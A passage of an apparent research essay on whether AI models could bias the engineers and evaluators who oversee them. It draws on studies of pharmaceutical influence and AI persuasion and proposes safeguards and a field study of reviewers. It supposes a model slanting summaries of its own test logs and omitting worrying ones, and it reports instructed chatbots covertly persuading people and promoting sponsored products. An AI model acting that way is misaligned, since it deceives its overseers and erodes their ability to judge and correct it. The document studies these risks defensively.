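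That would still leave open whether the company had trained the model to be favourable. To find out, the researchers could have the model summarise its own logs, those of another model from the same developer and those of another company's model. A slant toward itself alone would suggest that it behaves as if it had a stake of its own. A slant toward both of the developer's models would fit the company's influence better, although a shared style could also explain it. A slant toward all three would suggest that the model is too optimistic in general.

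Past decisions could also help show whether the employer or the model influenced engineers. If engineers became more lenient after receiving company shares, that would suggest the employer's influence, and if they did so after their team began using the model for summaries, that would suggest the model's. As in studies of drug company lunches, the comparison would need similar teams that had not received the shares or begun using the model.

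### Which human safeguards carry over

The safeguards that have worked on physicians and auditors all have possible counterparts for AI, but there is little evidence from AI itself.

| Safeguard | Version for AI | Evidence with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on contact | Fewer small approvals by users | Tested: a classifier caught far more dangerous commands than users did |
| Limits on contact | Memory resets or a cap on reliance | Mathematical model only |
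| Independent selection and pay | Outside evaluators | In use, but with no controlled comparison |
| Independent selection and pay | Random assignment and a central fund | Proposed only |
| Rotation | A new overseer or a different assistant model | Proposed only |
| Second opinion | Another AI model | Tested: models share many errors |
| Second opinion | A person who has not used the system | Proposed only |

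Limiting contact with a model makes it harder to learn about the model, because people learn about it by using it. This is less of a problem for hospitals that limit contact with drug representatives. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) counted informal monitoring during ordinary internal use among its safeguards. An engineer who works with a model all day may be the first to notice when it starts behaving strangely. A developer could keep that benefit by letting daily users report problems and leaving the release decision to people who rely on the model less.

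Outside evaluation is already common. Anthropic's system card cites testing by METR, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes independent external testing for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. But an evaluator that depends on the developer's goodwill for access to the next model has some of the same incentive to be lenient as the Gujarat auditors whose fees came from the factories they audited. Assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a central fund would weaken that incentive.

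Repeat checks should work even better with AI than they did in Gujarat. A factory's emissions can change in two weeks, but a saved copy of a model stays the same, so a second team can run exactly the same tests on the same model. Repeat checks are most useful for tests with a clear score and less useful for an overall judgement of risk. They protect mainly against the developer's influence. If both teams use the model under review to analyse their results, the model may still influence both sets of findings.

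Rotating overseers has a similar weakness. A new overseer has not spent years with the team's systems but may already use the same assistant, and may rely on it even more while learning the job. Changing the assistant would be easier, and developers often replace their models anyway, but a new model from the same developer may have had much the same training, and people may transfer their trust to it.

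A second opinion from someone who has not used the system avoids both problems, although that person may take longer to understand the evidence. The reviewer should form a view from the original logs before reading the model's summary. In the earlier example, where the summary left out two worrying logs out of 2,000, a reviewer who read 100 logs at random would have only about a 10% chance of finding at least one of them. It might work better for an unrelated model to choose its own twenty logs and for the reviewer to read every log that only one of the two models chose. The reviewer also needs the authority to delay the release. Jenkins and colleagues list authority among the conditions for effective human oversight, along with the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation and a procedure for raising concerns.

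## What laboratory studies of AI persuasion miss about long relationships

Nobody knows how well these safeguards would protect overseers, because nobody has measured how far AI systems shift overseers' judgement. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which members of the public talk with a chatbot, usually once, about politics or shopping. Some of these experiments found effects far larger than the few percent typical after a drug company lunch.

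### From fourteen minutes to eight weeks

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with laypeople, professional fundraisers and elite debaters as persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a partner who argued for it. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. AI models raised agreement by about 13 points compared with a chat on a neutral topic. The debaters, who included four world champions, raised it by about 8 points, although they had prepared for hours and could win cash bonuses.

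The AI models seem to have won by making many claims, with an average of 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited them to a debater's typing speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones.

Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An earlier experiment with nine-minute chats, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of its effect remained after one month.

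In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether a chatbot with a hidden commercial interest could influence a real choice. They let 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book to keep, after secretly marking a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Among readers who used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote them. Fewer than one in four readers in the chatbot group noticed any bias. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label reduced the share who chose a sponsored book only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

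The best evidence on longer contact shows a weaker effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, it began arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive chat at the end.

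Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. Weekly surveys did not clearly show the covert effect growing. One reason the effect was small is that the chatbot rarely had an opening to mention basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was meant to persuade never saw a mention. Rarity doesn't fully explain the result, because participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered the fewest, yet their opinions moved no further. The covert mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open chat.

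In all three experiments, the researchers told the model what to promote. The results therefore show what a model can do when instructed, but they are not evidence that it would do the same for its own purposes.

The figures also can't simply be carried over from one subject to another. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested one model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model was very effective at changing investment choices, less so with public policy, and least effective with health supplements. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt when it was told to use them, and 8.8% did when it was given only a goal. Yet it changed opinions about as often either way, so an evaluator who looked only for manipulative tactics could miss much of a model's influence.

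### Five differences from oversight

| | Persuasion experiments | AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Mostly members of the public | Engineers and professional evaluators |
| Duration | Usually one chat of 9 to 14 minutes | Daily use for months or years |
| Stakes | An opinion, an e-book or £1 | The release of a model that may be dangerous |
| Choice of whom to consult | Researchers assign the partner and often the topic | The employer often picks the assistant, but the reviewer can ask colleagues |
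| Outcome | Usually a rating | Approval, delay or restriction |

**Expertise.** Experts should be harder to sway, so on this point the experiments probably overstate the effect on overseers. But the evidence on physicians gives no reason to think experts are immune. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

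Experts may also be swayed by different things than voters are. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease before and after seeing an AI model's answer and its sources. The advice was useful overall, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, but it sometimes led physicians to abandon correct answers. When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. The numbers are small, but the pattern resembles a drug sales representative's use of journal articles to persuade a sceptical physician.

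By contrast, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in ordinary practice, compared the clinical notes of physicians whose patients had or had not used a chatbot before the consultation and found no systematic difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. However, the chatbot wasn't being used to persuade anyone, and a comparison of notes could easily miss a shift of a few percent.

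A study of a single chat probably understates the lasting effect of regular contact, because each new conversation can renew a shift that would otherwise fade. Suppose a monthly chat adds 10 points to someone's agreement and 40% of the accumulated shift survives until the next one. The shift right after each chat would be 10 points, then 14, then 15.6, levelling off just below 17. This assumes every chat works as well as the one before, which nobody has established and which Hackenburg and colleagues list as a question for future research.

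The drug studies give some reason to doubt that influence keeps growing with contact, as it does in Oberman's model of reliance. The rise in patients on a promoted drug faded within a year despite further payments. But lasting relationships involving meals still led cardiologists to prescribe more of the promoted statin, which suggests that influence can persist with contact.

People's feelings about a chatbot change over weeks in ways that one session can't reveal. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk with an AI model every weekday for four weeks. Some used a version that the researchers had made warmer and more relationship-seeking, and others used a colder version. In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point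 scale, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. But sadness at the end of conversations grew in all the groups, and it grew faster with the warmer versions. An evaluator who asked only how much people liked the model would have thought that they were becoming less attached to it.

**Stakes.** People may think harder about releasing a dangerous model than about an e-book, which would make the laboratory figures too high. No study of professionals has tested this by comparing the same attempt at persuasion with more or less at risk. Oncologists treating seriously ill patients prescribed more of a drug after a cheap lunch, so high stakes for someone else don't prevent influence. In the Munich gift experiment, the size of the client's loss hardly mattered, but the stakes were small. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether the difference in stakes makes the laboratory figures too high or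 too low.

Participants in most experiments have to talk to the persuader, but physicians can turn a sales representative away. In Huang and colleagues' study, more altruistic physicians accepted fewer payments. Laboratory estimates of persuasion are probably too high for people who can choose whom to consult, and the eight-week experiment supports this.

Overseers may have less freedom than those voters did. The covert chatbot had a chance to influence people only when they mentioned jobs or money, but an engineer who asks a model to summarise its own test results gives the model that chance every time. If the employer also provides only one assistant, the assigned chat in the laboratory may be the closer comparison. Freedom doesn't guarantee protection either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians with 20 hours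 of AI training could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

Repeated contact with an AI model may also change whom people want to ask for advice. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss personal relationships with an AI model on five consecutive days. Participants said they became more willing to follow its advice over that time, and in two of the three groups they became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Every group talked with an AI model, so some of this change might have come from people getting used to the questions. But if overseers reacted similarly, they would gradually stop using the second opinions that are supposed to protect them.

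A change of opinion matters to oversight only if it changes what the overseer does. If an engineer approves only when her confidence is above 70, a 13-point rise changes her decision if she starts at 60 but not if she starts at 40.

Decisions can also change even when opinions don't, as when the Munich students knowingly chose worse products after a gift. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which covered 14,779 people, found that AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. Another experiment, *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), measured approval directly, and 38% to 44% of participants switched from approving the experts' position to rejecting it after talking with an AI. The field evidence on professionals consists mostly of decisions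 and includes few measurements of opinion, so it can't show whether opinion ratings overstate or understate the effect on overseers' decisions.

### How many decisions it takes to see a small effect

Some of these errors make laboratory estimates too high and others too low, and nobody knows by how much, so a laboratory result can't be corrected to give an estimate for overseers. Someone would have to measure the effect on overseers directly, and it may be small. For example, if contact with an AI system raised reviewers' approval rate from 50% to 52%, the relative increase would be 4%, about the same as the increase in spending on a cancer drug after a physician receives a payment.

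The number of independent decisions needed in each group, one with contact and one without, is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. With rates of 0.50 and 0.52, the bracket is 0.4996 and the divisor is 0.0004, so n is about 9,800.

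A study of 300 people who each made one decision would have about a 6% chance of detecting this effect, barely above its 5% chance of a false alarm. It would have an 80% chance only if the approval rate rose by about 16 points. A small study that found no effect would therefore be poor evidence that overseers are safe from influence.

By the same arithmetic, a rise from 50% to 52% is 0.04 standard deviations, slightly more than the 0.034 that Velez and colleagues describe as modest in their eight-week experiment. On a yes-or-no version of one question, they estimated a shift of 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. Their conclusion that covert persuasion did far less than an open argument is well supported, but their results are also compatible with a shift as large as the one that costs health insurers millions.

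Decisions by the same reviewer are correlated, so the study needs more of them. Say 100 reviewers in each group make 98 decisions each, which gives the required 9,800. Some reviewers are habitually lenient, so any two decisions by the same person might have a correlation of 0.05. Correcting for this means dividing the number of decisions by 1 + 97 × 0.05, or 5.85, which leaves the equivalent of about 1,700 independent decisions. At 98 decisions each, the study would need almost 600 reviewers in each group. Comparing reviewers with their own earlier decisions recovers some of this loss, because a reviewer who was always lenient no longer looks like one the system has influenced.

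### A field study of reviewers

The prescribing research suggests how to do this. A developer makes too few release decisions to study, but its reviewers make many smaller ones, such as whether a test log shows dangerous behaviour. A study could use those decisions in four steps:

1. Record reviewers' decisions for several months before they begin using a new assistant.
2. Assign reviewers at random to different assistants, for example the model under review or an unrelated one, and assign cases to reviewers at random.
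3. Log the date of every contact and continue recording decisions.
4. Give a random sample of the cases to people who have never used either assistant. They work from the original logs, with plenty of time, and don't know what the reviewer decided or which assistant helped.

Random assignment removes the problem of targeting. It also seems practical over several weeks. *Talk2AI* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of four AI models and had them discuss the same topic with it for four weeks. The dated contacts then allow an event study of each reviewer's decisions.

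Comparing the two groups' approval rates measures how much more one assistant influences reviewers than the other. A slant that both assistants share would cancel out, so a third group with no assistant would be useful. The blind re-review measures distortion. The table shows invented results for 1,000 cases per group, of which the blind panel would approve 500.

| | Unrelated assistant | Model under review, if it informs | Model under review, if it distorts |
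|---|---|---|---|
| Cases approved | 520 | 540 | 540 |
| Approved against the panel's view | 100 | 90 | 120 |
| Refused against the panel's view | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| Total disagreements with the panel | 180 | 140 | 200 |

The model under review has the same influence in the last two columns, leading to 20 more approvals in each, but this brings reviewers closer to the panel's judgement in one column and takes them further from it in the other.

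It would also help to give reviewers some cases without an assistant. If they approved more of those too, contact with the assistant would have changed their judgement, not just the summaries they read. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) used a similar check in healthcare. It gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot, which affected their physicians' decisions, and found no sign that the effect had spread to the same physicians' other patients.

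In the shopping experiment, Salvi and colleagues used an easier way to find out what people would decide with better information. They told participants which books had been sponsored and asked them again whether they wanted to keep their book or take a dollar instead. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot. Those who still kept it may have thought the book was good, or they may still have believed the sales talk. Asking overseers to reconsider would leave the same doubt, so the second judgement should come from someone else.

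The most basic obstacle is finding enough reviewers. Few developers could supply 1,200 for two groups, so several companies would have to pool their results despite their different cases and standards. Grading each log's severity from 0 to 100, instead of approving or rejecting it, would usually reveal a small shift with fewer decisions, but a change in severity scores might never affect a release.

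Models also change faster than drugs. If a developer replaces the assistant after three months, the study covers two short relationships per reviewer instead of one long one. The researchers could ask the company to keep the old version running for the reviewers in the study, though the company may not want those reviewers to use an outdated tool. Or the researchers could treat the replacement as another dated event and test whether reviewers' trust carries over to the new model.

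The hardest problem is that experts may not agree on the right answer. Chanda and colleagues could score their physicians against an answer key, but no such key exists for whether a model is safe enough to release. Suppose the blind panel is wrong in a random 20% of cases. A real increase of 20 errors per 1,000 cases would then appear as only 12 extra disagreements with the panel, and the study would need nearly three times as many cases to detect it. A larger panel would reduce random mistakes but not mistakes that all its members share.

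*DeliberationBench* (2026) offers a possible standard for questions without a known answer. It compares changes in people's opinions after talking with an AI model to those seen in deliberative polls, where people study balanced material and discuss it together. Reviewers could do the same with a sample of disputed cases, with someone arguing for each side. The result would still be a judgement rather than a fact, and the organisers would need participants who don't already use the same AI model at work.
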